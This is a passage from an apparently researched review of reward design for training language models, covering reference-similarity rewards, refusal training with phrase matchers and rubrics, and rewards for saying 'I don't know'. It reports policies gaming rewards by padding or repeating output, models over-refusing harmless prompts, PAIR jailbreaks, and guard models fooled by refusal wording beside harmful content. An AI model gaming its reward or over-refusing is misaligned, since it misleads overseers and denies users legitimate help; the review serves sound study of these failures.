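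The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In the first, imitating the references improved the model greatly, and so did using BLEU as the reward. In the second, imitation made the model much worse, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the references, which came from a Reddit forum with casual and sometimes incorrect answers. A similarity reward moves the model toward the reference, which helps only if the reference is better than what the model would have written. A developer can check this with little effort before training by having people compare the references with the model's own replies.

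### Beating a reference instead of resembling it

A reward can also depend on whether a reply is better than a reference. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with rewards for empathy. One of their reward models, WorldPM, scores each reply. They used either the raw score as the reward or the probability that the reply was better than a fixed, high-quality reference. The second reward doesn't require the reply to resemble the reference.

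The policy began to game the raw score after about 3,000 samples by writing ever longer replies. Using the reference delayed this to about 4,000 samples. A yes-or-no reward for beating the reference also delayed gaming compared with using the probability of beating it, but none of these changes made WorldPM safe. WorldPM had picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The good replies in its training data were usually longer than the bad ones, and Zhang and colleagues think it learned to rely on length.

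The reference probably helped only a little because it doesn't change how replies rank within a GRPO group. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of beating the reference depends on the reply's score minus the reference's score. All replies in a group are compared with the same reference, so if WorldPM scores a longer reply higher, that reply still gets the higher reward. The rule does limit how much a larger lead adds to the reward. A reply that scores 2 points above the reference has an 88% chance of beating it, and one that scores 4 points above has a 98% chance, so doubling the lead adds only 0.10 to the reward. Versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation would undo part of this effect.

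### Gaming the count

When the reward counts matching points instead of words, a policy can game the way the points are counted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases of this. The policy was a judge that read two replies, criticized them and chose the one it considered better. Rewarding only the choice would also reward lucky guesses. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a bonus when the policy's critique made the same points as a human expert's, and used another language model to measure the overlap.

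They first measured recall, the share of the human's points that the policy also made. On 49 hand-labeled examples, recall was the most accurate measure they tried, at 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the comparison. In training, the policy learned to produce a very large number of critiques, which made it more likely that some would match the human's. Its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell, so high accuracy on fixed examples had again failed to predict how the measure would work as a reward.

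The researchers switched to F1, which penalizes points that don't match. Late in longer runs, the policy started to repeat identical critiques, its outputs became excessively long, and it chose the better reply less often. The researchers don't explain exactly how repetition raised the score, but double counting could have raised it. Suppose the human made two points and the policy made four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.33. If the policy repeats the matching point five more times and every copy counts, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. BLEU prevents this kind of inflation by limiting credit for repeated words. Wang and colleagues told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first, though they don't report how well this worked.

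The similarity bonus still raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4% (both averages calculated from the individual scores). But the policy earned the bonus only when it also chose the correct reply, so every reward depended on a label. The researchers caution that the method may not carry over to fully open-ended tasks, which have neither such labels nor human critiques.

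In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related exploit in emotion recognition. Their model watches a video and lists words for the emotions a person shows, and the reward is an F1 score against human labels. The score merges synonyms and related emotions before counting, so that "joyful" is not marked wrong when the label is "happy". Extra synonyms don't lower the score, and every extra word is another chance to match a label, so the model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

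The team tried three penalties. When the model lists n words and the human labels contain m, with n greater than m, the reward is multiplied by one of these factors:

| Penalty | Factor | With 3 labels and 6 words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 |
| Medium | m / n | 0.50 |
| Loose | log m / log n | 0.61 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the strict, medium and loose versions. Lian and colleagues recommend the medium or loose version because the strict one made the reward deteriorate during training. But in the loose formula, log m is zero when there is only one correct label, so a list of two words gets no reward even if one of them is right.

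The policy with the overlong lists scored highest because the test used the same kind of score as the reward. Only someone reading the output would have seen a problem. Still, the penalties lowered the score by less than a point, while reinforcement learning had added more than five points over ordinary training on the same data, so long lists explain little of the improvement.

### What a reference leaves open

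References counter the padding that rubrics encouraged, since they indicate how long an answer should be and what it should include. The penalty for emotion words similarly relies on human labels to set how long a list should be. A reference can also supply facts. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, and BLEU favored the reply with the right figure and the headings for both languages.

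The drawback is that a good reply can differ from the reference. BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics and reasoning, probably because there are many ways to write the same solution. Extra references improved agreement with users, presumably by covering more of the acceptable replies. In training, however, five references per prompt gave a lower average benchmark score (44.2) than the single reference that came with the original dataset (45.3). For tone, no set of references can cover every considerate reply, and a response that comforts one person may strike another as intrusive.

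A reply can also copy the reference's wording but reverse its meaning, as in the earlier example about running tests. With refusals, this reverses the decision. "I can help you with that request" shares six of its seven words with the reference "I can't help you with that request". Its embedding similarity may also be high because only one word differs. A developer would need to check the decision separately and could then use similarity only to score the wording.

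Reports about a model's own conduct raise a different problem, because the right answer depends on what the model did. "I did not run the tests" is an honest reference answer only for attempts in which the model ran no tests. If the developer writes that answer in advance and uses it for every attempt, the reward will teach the model to give it even when it ran the tests.

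## Can refusal be trained by phrase matching or written rules?

Refusal suits rule-checked rewards better than honesty or tone does. A developer can label each prompt harmful or harmless, and a program can then check whether the model refused the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, such rewards made models much harder to trick into helping with harmful requests, sometimes in fewer than 200 training steps. The rewards did little to improve the reasoning behind a refusal unless they also scored that reasoning. Models trained without enough harmless prompts also began to refuse questions that only sounded dangerous.

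### A label and a list of phrases

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a minimal version of the method. It trained on 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them altered to disguise the request, along with 3,000 ordinary prompts and XSTest, a public set that includes harmless questions with alarming words.

An instruction tells the model to reason about safety between one pair of tags and then to answer between another pair. If the model judges the request unsafe, it should answer with something like "Sorry, I can't comply". Two simple programs then check the output. One looks for the tags. The other searches the answer for about 20 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counts the answer as a refusal if it begins with or contains any of them. The safety reward is

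R = r₁F + r₂M for a harmful prompt

R = r₁F − r₂M for a harmless prompt

where F is 1 if the tags are correct, M is 1 if the answer matches a phrase, and r₁ and r₂ are fixed weights. On harmless prompts, an answer that matches no phrase can also earn a helpfulness bonus. A learned reward model scores the group's answers, and each answer earns the number of standard deviations by which it beats the group's average, or nothing if it falls below.

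The formula does not score the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues expect good reasoning to develop anyway because it helps the model make the right decision, as it does in mathematics.

The weights also determine how sure a model should be before it refuses. Suppose it thinks a prompt is harmful with probability p. Leaving aside the reward for correct tags, refusing earns pr₂ − (1 − p)r₂ on average. Answering earns (1 − p)h, where h is the average helpfulness bonus. Refusing therefore pays when

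p > (r₂ + h) / (2r₂ + h)

Without the bonus, the threshold is 50%. With r₂ = 1 and h = 0.4, about the average bonus if the scores follow a bell curve, it is 58%. The same threshold applies to every subject, though a developer would probably want a model to refuse a question about nerve agents at a much lower probability than a question about picking locks.

### Four replies to one harmful request

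Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's house while the neighbor is away. The table gives the scores for four invented replies, with both weights set to 1 and the tags correct.

| Reply | Matches a phrase | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't comply." | Yes | 2 |
| "I can't help, because the law forbids any discussion of locks." | Yes | 2 |
| "I'm sorry you two don't get along. Here is how to get in: ..." | Yes | 2 |
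| "That would be burglary, and I won't help with it. If you're locked out of your own home, call a locksmith." | No | 1 |

The bare template, the invented law and the break-in instructions all earn the same reward. The fourth reply is the most useful refusal, but it earns the least because the list includes "I will not" but omits "I won't". If the policy produced all four, training would make the fourth less likely, even though it is the only one that gives a truthful explanation.

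On harmless prompts, the matcher makes the opposite mistake and counts good answers as refusals. A good letter of apology would lose a point because it almost has to contain "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". A story in which someone says "I am not afraid" would lose one too, because the list includes "I am not".

The third reply, which contains both an apology and the instructions, is the dangerous one. Under AlphaAlign it earns no more than the apology alone, because the helpfulness bonus applies only to harmless prompts. If a developer rewarded helpfulness on every prompt, this reply would earn the most.

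The sample refusals that Zhang and colleagues print all consist of the template alone. This is template mimicry, but the designers asked for it by putting the wording in the prompt. Users get no explanation or safer alternative, and a program that only looks for phrases can't detect that these are missing.

### Gains and costs of the phrase matcher

Zhang and colleagues tested resistance to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. They measured over-refusal with harmless requests from CoCoNot, a benchmark of prompts that resemble ones a model should decline.

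| Model | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alike prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

Over-refusal fell in the two smaller models but rose in the largest. Accuracy on grade-school math rose in both Qwen models but fell by 8.3 points in the Llama model.

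Training the 7B model to imitate fixed refusals also reduced PAIR's success rate to 0.2%, but the resulting model handled only 87.3% of the look-alike prompts correctly, so at 7B the reward's advantage over imitation was in answering harmless questions. A third method, Circuit Breaker, disrupts the internal activity that precedes harmful output. It did better than AlphaAlign on look-alike prompts (98.9%) and about as well against PAIR (0.4%), though it complied more often with plain harmful requests.

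The way the researchers scored attacks weakens the safety figures. They checked each reply with the refusal matcher first and then with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. If a match was enough to count an attack as failed, as the order suggests, then a reply that apologized and went on to give break-in instructions would have counted as a failed attack. A policy trained to produce the listed phrases would have had an advantage on this test even if it had not become safer.

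A later comparison suggests that much of the gain was real. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaAlign on a different 7-billion-parameter model and scored the replies with Llama Guard. The score rose from 53.2% to 95.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and from 52.1% to 86.6% on StrongReject, a set of plainer ones. Two other methods reached 99% on StrongReject.

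The training labels also limit what the reward can teach. One sample prompt, labeled "unsafe", asks for "outrageous and humorous" ways for students in a fictional contest to outwit an exam, and tells the model to begin as if giving real instructions for cheating. AlphaAlign refuses, while a rival model suggests whispering walls and paper planes. Zhang and colleagues present the refusal as the better result, but many people would prefer the humorous answer.

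### Rules instead of phrases

The main alternative is an older rubric that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI. It consists of yes-or-no criteria, which they call propositions. These cover the style of a refusal and whether the reply complies with any part of the request.

For each proposition, the reward uses the probability that the grading model assigns to "yes" rather than a yes-or-no answer, so a doubtful case gets partial credit. Written rules specify which combinations of propositions are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of prompt. For example, a request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and a refusal, while someone who describes suicidal feelings should get a reply that acknowledges those feelings.

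The total reward for a reply is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where H is the score from a learned helpfulness model, each φ is a grading result, and each w is a weight. Rather than choose the weights by hand, the researchers had a model write four replies of varying quality to each prompt. They then fitted the weights so that better replies outscored worse ones. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimizes

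max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model gives break-in instructions 3 points and a refusal 1 point, the rules must add at least 3 points more to the refusal than to the instructions. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

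An accurate grader would distinguish most of the four replies above. The reply with break-in instructions would lose many points for complying. "I won't help with it" would count as a refusal, though it might lose a few points for lacking an apology. The reply that cites an invented law would probably still pass, because the example propositions cover apology, tone, logic and compliance, but not whether a stated reason is true.

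Mu and colleagues compared three large models in a blind human evaluation of 353 prompts.

| Training | Safe replies | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages and penalizes an imbalance between them. The model trained with rules scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained on human feedback entirely because it over-refused less, since the human-feedback model was safer. A developer who weights unsafe replies more heavily than F1 does could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model.

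The model trained with rules scored only 1.3 points higher than the model with no safety training, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements. But that comparison understates the value of safety training. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model without safety training gave safe replies 69% of the time by automatic scoring, compared with 96% for the model trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained with human feedback.

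The first version of the human-feedback model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained again, and the table shows the corrected version. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors are quicker to find and fix in rules than in human feedback, but it doesn't show that well-balanced human feedback would do worse.

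Larger graders were far more accurate, but the trained policy was about equally safe whatever the grader's size. Larger graders did reduce over-refusal, because the weaker ones mostly taught the policy to refuse. A developer who measured only safety would have seen little reason to use a better grader.

The human evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policy well. They were qualified to judge whether a reply followed the policy, but their verdicts are weak evidence of whether outsiders would agree with the policy itself. The prompt labels also introduced errors. Automatic and human labels agreed on 90% of the prompts that the automatic system marked for refusal and 85% of those it marked for an answer.

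### Letting the model look up the rules

Later work still combines several simple judgments but changes the judge. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a searchable document with 107 safety terms to the model and let the model choose when to consult it. A safe reply to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1.5. A reply to a harmless but sensitive prompt gets 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for answering. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, judges both safety and whether the reply answers the prompt.

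Models sometimes cited made-up rules as if they had looked them up, so another judge checked for this and cut the whole reward to zero when it found a case. A phrase matcher would have given full credit to a refusal that cited a made-up rule. The policy also came to consult the rules too often, so training was changed to give more weight to whichever choice, consulting or not, was rarer within each group of replies.

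The 4-billion-parameter model was trained by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. The table gives refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Test | Before any training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 19.8% | 47.2% | 6.0% |
| XSTest | 3.2% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| OKTest | 5.3% | 12.3% | 9.7% |

Average safety across five other tests rose from 65.7% before training to 98.9% at the end. The fall on OR-Bench-Hard probably overstates the improvement, because the sensitive training prompts came from the same benchmark family. On the other two sets, reinforcement learning reversed only part of the damage from imitation. Qwen3Guard helped set the reward and also judged the final models, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would have scored well on the tests too.

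### When refusal wording stands in for safety

This overlap is more worrying because many guard models treat refusal wording as evidence that a reply is safe, even when the rest of the reply is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in *When Refusal Looks Safe* and traced it to skewed training data. One widely used training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on it can learn to look for the refusal and neglect the rest of the reply.

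Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also have this weakness, though their training data is undisclosed. Guards trained on a wider variety of safe replies were much less prone to it. Suppressing a small number of internal components involved in the shortcut reduced the mean failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

AlphaAlign's two evaluation steps therefore share a weakness. A reply that combines refusal wording with harmful content passes the matcher by design, and the same wording makes the guard more likely to miss the harm. Neither study reports a policy that learned to write such replies. An evaluator could rule this out by removing the refusal sentence and having the guard judge the rest.

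Stock refusals can also affect which questions a model declines. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models by imitation on 256 safety examples and about 1,000 ordinary ones. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the wording of the replies. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training replies to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|
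| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 60% |
| Reason alone | 71% |
| Reason alone, naming the requested act | 80% |

The model trained on stock refusals with reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone explained it, and still discouraged the user from blowing up a house. But the reasons-only model was slightly less safe. It complied with 2% of harmful requests on one test and 6% on another, while the stock-refusal model complied with 2% on both.

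Kim and Kim suggest that starting refusals with a fixed sentence encourages the model to associate refusal with alarming words rather than with what the user wants. If so, AlphaAlign rewards wording that makes false refusals more likely. It also gives no reward to a refusal that states only the reason. But unlike imitation training on harmful requests, AlphaAlign takes away reward when the fixed sentence appears in reply to a harmless prompt. This may explain why over-refusal didn't rise on its two smaller models.

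### Keywords and chat formatting

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, looked for such associations during reinforcement learning and describe three phases in a typical run. For about the first 40 steps, the policy ties refusal to the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. From then until about step 100, it increasingly relies on sensitive words, and over-refusal keeps rising. After that, nearly every reply earns the full reward, so the policy has little to learn from. The access-rule checker that graded only the verdict stalled training in the same way.

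The researchers then tried to remove both shortcuts. To find the words that trigger refusal, they masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed:

S = | average log-probability with the word masked − average log-probability with the word visible |

The averages cover the words of a refusal the model had already written. A word with a high S strongly affects the decision. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests containing the same words, such as questions about defending a computer system, and the policy lost reward for refusing them. To deal with the template, the researchers hid its markers from the model and trained it to give the same safe reply without them.

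The table covers a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The template column shows how many points the model's safety score fell when the researchers removed the template.

| Training | Safety | Harmless prompts refused | Loss without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.9% | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| With harmless look-alikes only | 98.4% | 28.7% | 12.9 |
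| With template training only | 99.3% | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| With both | 97.1% | 31.0% | 3.6 |

The model trained with ordinary GRPO had the highest safety score, which was nearly perfect, but it also refused three-quarters of the harmless test prompts.

The harmless look-alikes account for almost all of the reduction in over-refusal, and the template training added nothing. But when used alone, the look-alikes nearly doubled the loss without the template. Blocking one shortcut apparently made the policy rely more on the other, so a developer who repairs a reward should also test for cues that weren't a problem before.

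Even with both changes, the model refused harmless prompts far more often than before training. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate from 3.0% to 20.3%.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A separate problem is that AlphaAlign does not score the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores the safety of both the answer and the reasoning before it. Each table cell gives the answer score, then the reasoning score.

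| Model size | Before training | AlphaAlign | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.0 / 11.0 | 91.1 / 11.4 | 95.8 / 30.6 |
| 7B | 71.8 / 24.6 | 78.1 / 13.0 | 98.9 / 77.9 |
| 14B | 85.1 / 38.4 | 97.1 / 15.1 | 99.8 / 76.3 |

AlphaAlign made answers safer at every model size, but the reasoning score stayed flat on the smallest model and fell by roughly half or more on the others. These results contradict the hope that good reasoning will develop when only the answer earns a reward. Zhang and colleagues did find that AlphaAlign made words such as "illegal" more probable early in the output, but a model can use such words without analyzing the request.

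The comparison has some weaknesses, including that Sun and colleagues tested a rival's method on models its designers hadn't used. Reasoning scores also varied widely among runs that used one overall safety reward. With one algorithm, the 7B model scored 46.0 and the 14B model scored 12.3, while with another they scored 27.3 and 40.9. The fall under AlphaAlign is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size means little.

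SAVeR² replaces the phrase matcher with four scores from a judge, GPT-4o:

R = reasoning + harmlessness + consistency + usefulness

The reasoning score requires an explicit assessment of whether the request is safe. The harmlessness score covers both the reasoning and the answer, and the consistency score requires the two to agree. The usefulness score rewards constructive advice alongside a refusal. A different model writes guidance for each prompt in advance, such as what harmful content to look for.

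On the 7B model, removing the consistency score lowered a combined measure of reasoning and answers from 78.0 to 47.9. This is good evidence that the consistency score affects behavior, but weaker evidence that it improves judgment, because the benchmark measures much the same thing as the reward. A model can also satisfy the consistency score by choosing an answer first and then writing reasoning to match.

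The high scores also came with heavy over-refusal. Without harmless prompts in training, SAVeR² refused 47.7% of harmless test prompts, compared with 4.7% for the model it started from. When the researchers added harmless prompts and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, but average safety also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%. The 7B model's safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts.

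### Paying for dangerous thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take nearly the opposite view of reasoning, arguing that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. In tests on 1,000 harmful prompts, four open models rarely considered a dangerous line of thought, and when one did, its answer was more likely to be harmful. Kim and Kumar conclude that a model should learn to explore the dangerous reading of a request and still return to a safe answer, because this would help it tell harmful requests from ambiguous ones.

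The reward therefore combines two opposing goals. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score from a moderation model, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its own harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole output did not work well. The policy soon learned to give safe answers, and the reward for harmful reasoning then dominated training. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The researchers then dropped replies whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful instead of more. Training became stable only when they applied the reasoning reward just to the reasoning and the answer reward just to the answer.

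The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. A model rewarded only for its answers scored 0.892, and one given the combined reward over the whole output scored 0.910. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, which slightly favors uneven results. For example, rates of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, while two rates of 0.9 give 0.900. F1 would rank these two cases the other way, so these scores are not comparable with the F1 scores from the OpenAI study.

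SEAR was also safer when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of prompts, its answers scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for answers. This supports the claim that SEAR learned to recover from harmful reasoning.

SAVeR² penalizes harmful content in the reasoning, while SEAR rewards it. Each approach has some experimental support, and the choice depends partly on who will see the reasoning. If users can read it, a dangerous plan still reaches them even when the answer is a refusal. If they see only the answer, letting the model explore a bad interpretation may be worth the risk. No experiment here compares the two rewards on the same model and tests, so it is unclear which reduces over-refusal more.

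## Does paying for "I don't know" make a model honest?

Developers can label harmful prompts in advance, but not the questions a model should answer with "I don't know", because the questions a model can answer correctly differ between models and change during training. Several groups have instead rewarded abstaining more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this often cut false answers by more than half, though it usually cut some correct answers too. When the penalty for errors was too high for the model's accuracy, some models abstained on nearly everything, including problems they had reliably solved before.

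### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In one, the model learns to predict text, but it can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, if it has rarely seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

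Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses outscores the one that admits uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

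The same scoring has the same effect when it is used as a training reward. In a GRPO group, abstentions and wrong answers get the same reward, so training never favors an abstention over a wrong answer. Whenever the group also contains a right answer, training makes abstention less likely.

### How sure does a model need to be?

The simplest remedy pays +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

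p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 3 it is 75%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. With λ = 1, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer. With λ = 3, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain, even though its answer would probably be right.

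The table shows the advantages (reward minus the group's average) in a group of four replies, one right, two wrong and one abstaining.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| Each wrong reply | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 | +1.25 |

λ is the number of right answers it takes to make up for a wrong one, so a trivia app and a hospital would use different values.

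Some studies fix the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the abstention reward, a, instead. The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, so a = 0.5 gives the same threshold as λ = 3. With a = −1, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, which brings back the right-or-wrong reward.

### Fewer false answers, and what they cost

In *TruthRL*, first released in September 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B did when it could read retrieved documents. Some of the percentages are sums or differences of published ones.

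| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention. Setting the abstention reward to 0 cut false answers to less than half the original rate, and the model still answered more questions correctly than before training.

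Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 removed more correct answers (6.1 points) than false ones (3.6 points). This is roughly the expected result, since the higher reward should make the model give up answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues prefer the reward of 0 because it gives the largest difference between correct and false answers, a measure in which each false answer cancels one correct answer (λ = 1). If a false answer cancels three correct ones, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 = 3.1, and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6.

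Without retrieved documents, the reward reduced false answers even more but no longer raised accuracy. Llama's false answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and its correct answers from 40.1% to 38.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, false answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7% and correct ones from 30.6% to 24.9%.

Most of the abstentions seem appropriate. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the trained Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. On GSM8K, grade-school math problems not used in training, it abstained on only 2.7% and solved slightly more than before. A model trained by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

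Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, vary the penalty λ instead and call the method Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried stating the penalty in the prompt. Eleven leading models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when the prompt said that a wrong answer would lose 100 points, which implies that a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

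They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, it solved about 84% and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% of its replies were wrong or badly formatted. On competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. Raising λ to 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems.

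A model that abstains on one attempt in these runs may still be able to solve the problem. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model again after each abstention, up to 64 times in all, its abstention rate fell by 19 percentage points to 0.5%, and it solved 92.5% of the puzzles. Of those 19 points, 15 became correct answers.

### When models stop answering

Higher penalties sometimes made the puzzle model abstain far too much. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at about step 80, but on only about 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it eventually abstained on everything. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

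Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found the same problem at much lower penalties. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with a reward of −1 for wrong answers. Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen answered 67.5%.

| Model | Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | False | Abstained |
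|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite, 2B | −0.25 | 38% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite, 2B | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite, 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, 4B | −0.25 | 38% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, 4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen, 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

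Granite went from answering nearly everything to abstaining on most questions as the threshold passed its average accuracy. A model with little idea which questions it could answer would behave this way, because it would have to treat them all alike. Qwen was more selective, but training helped it less than the comparison with the untrained model suggests. When simply offered an "I don't know" option, without any training, Qwen gave correct answers to 65.4% of questions and false answers to 27.3%. Training with an abstention reward of 0 left the rate of false answers the same and lowered the rate of correct ones by ten percentage points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

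On open-ended mathematics, the reward failed in the opposite way. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of problems. It got 26% wrong, compared with 34% for the model that never abstained, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66%. The eight-point drop in errors therefore came with a much larger, 31-point drop in correct answers.

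If a model is rewarded for abstaining, a checker that wrongly rejects correct answers can stop it from answering at all. In the experiments on sums, such a checker only delayed learning. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge in their training runs with a simple rule-based check, false answers fell to 3.6%, but the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A likely reason is that the rule rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time and the checker rejects a third of its right answers, only 40% of its answers are accepted, which is below the 50% threshold.

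Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether average accuracy predicts this collapse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% of GSM8K training problems when it answered, so abstaining on everything should start to pay when λ exceeds 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They tried penalties on both sides of that value:

- With λ of about 0.6 or 1.9, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of test problems.
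- With λ of about 2.9, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose above the new threshold of 75% within 40 steps.
- With λ of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

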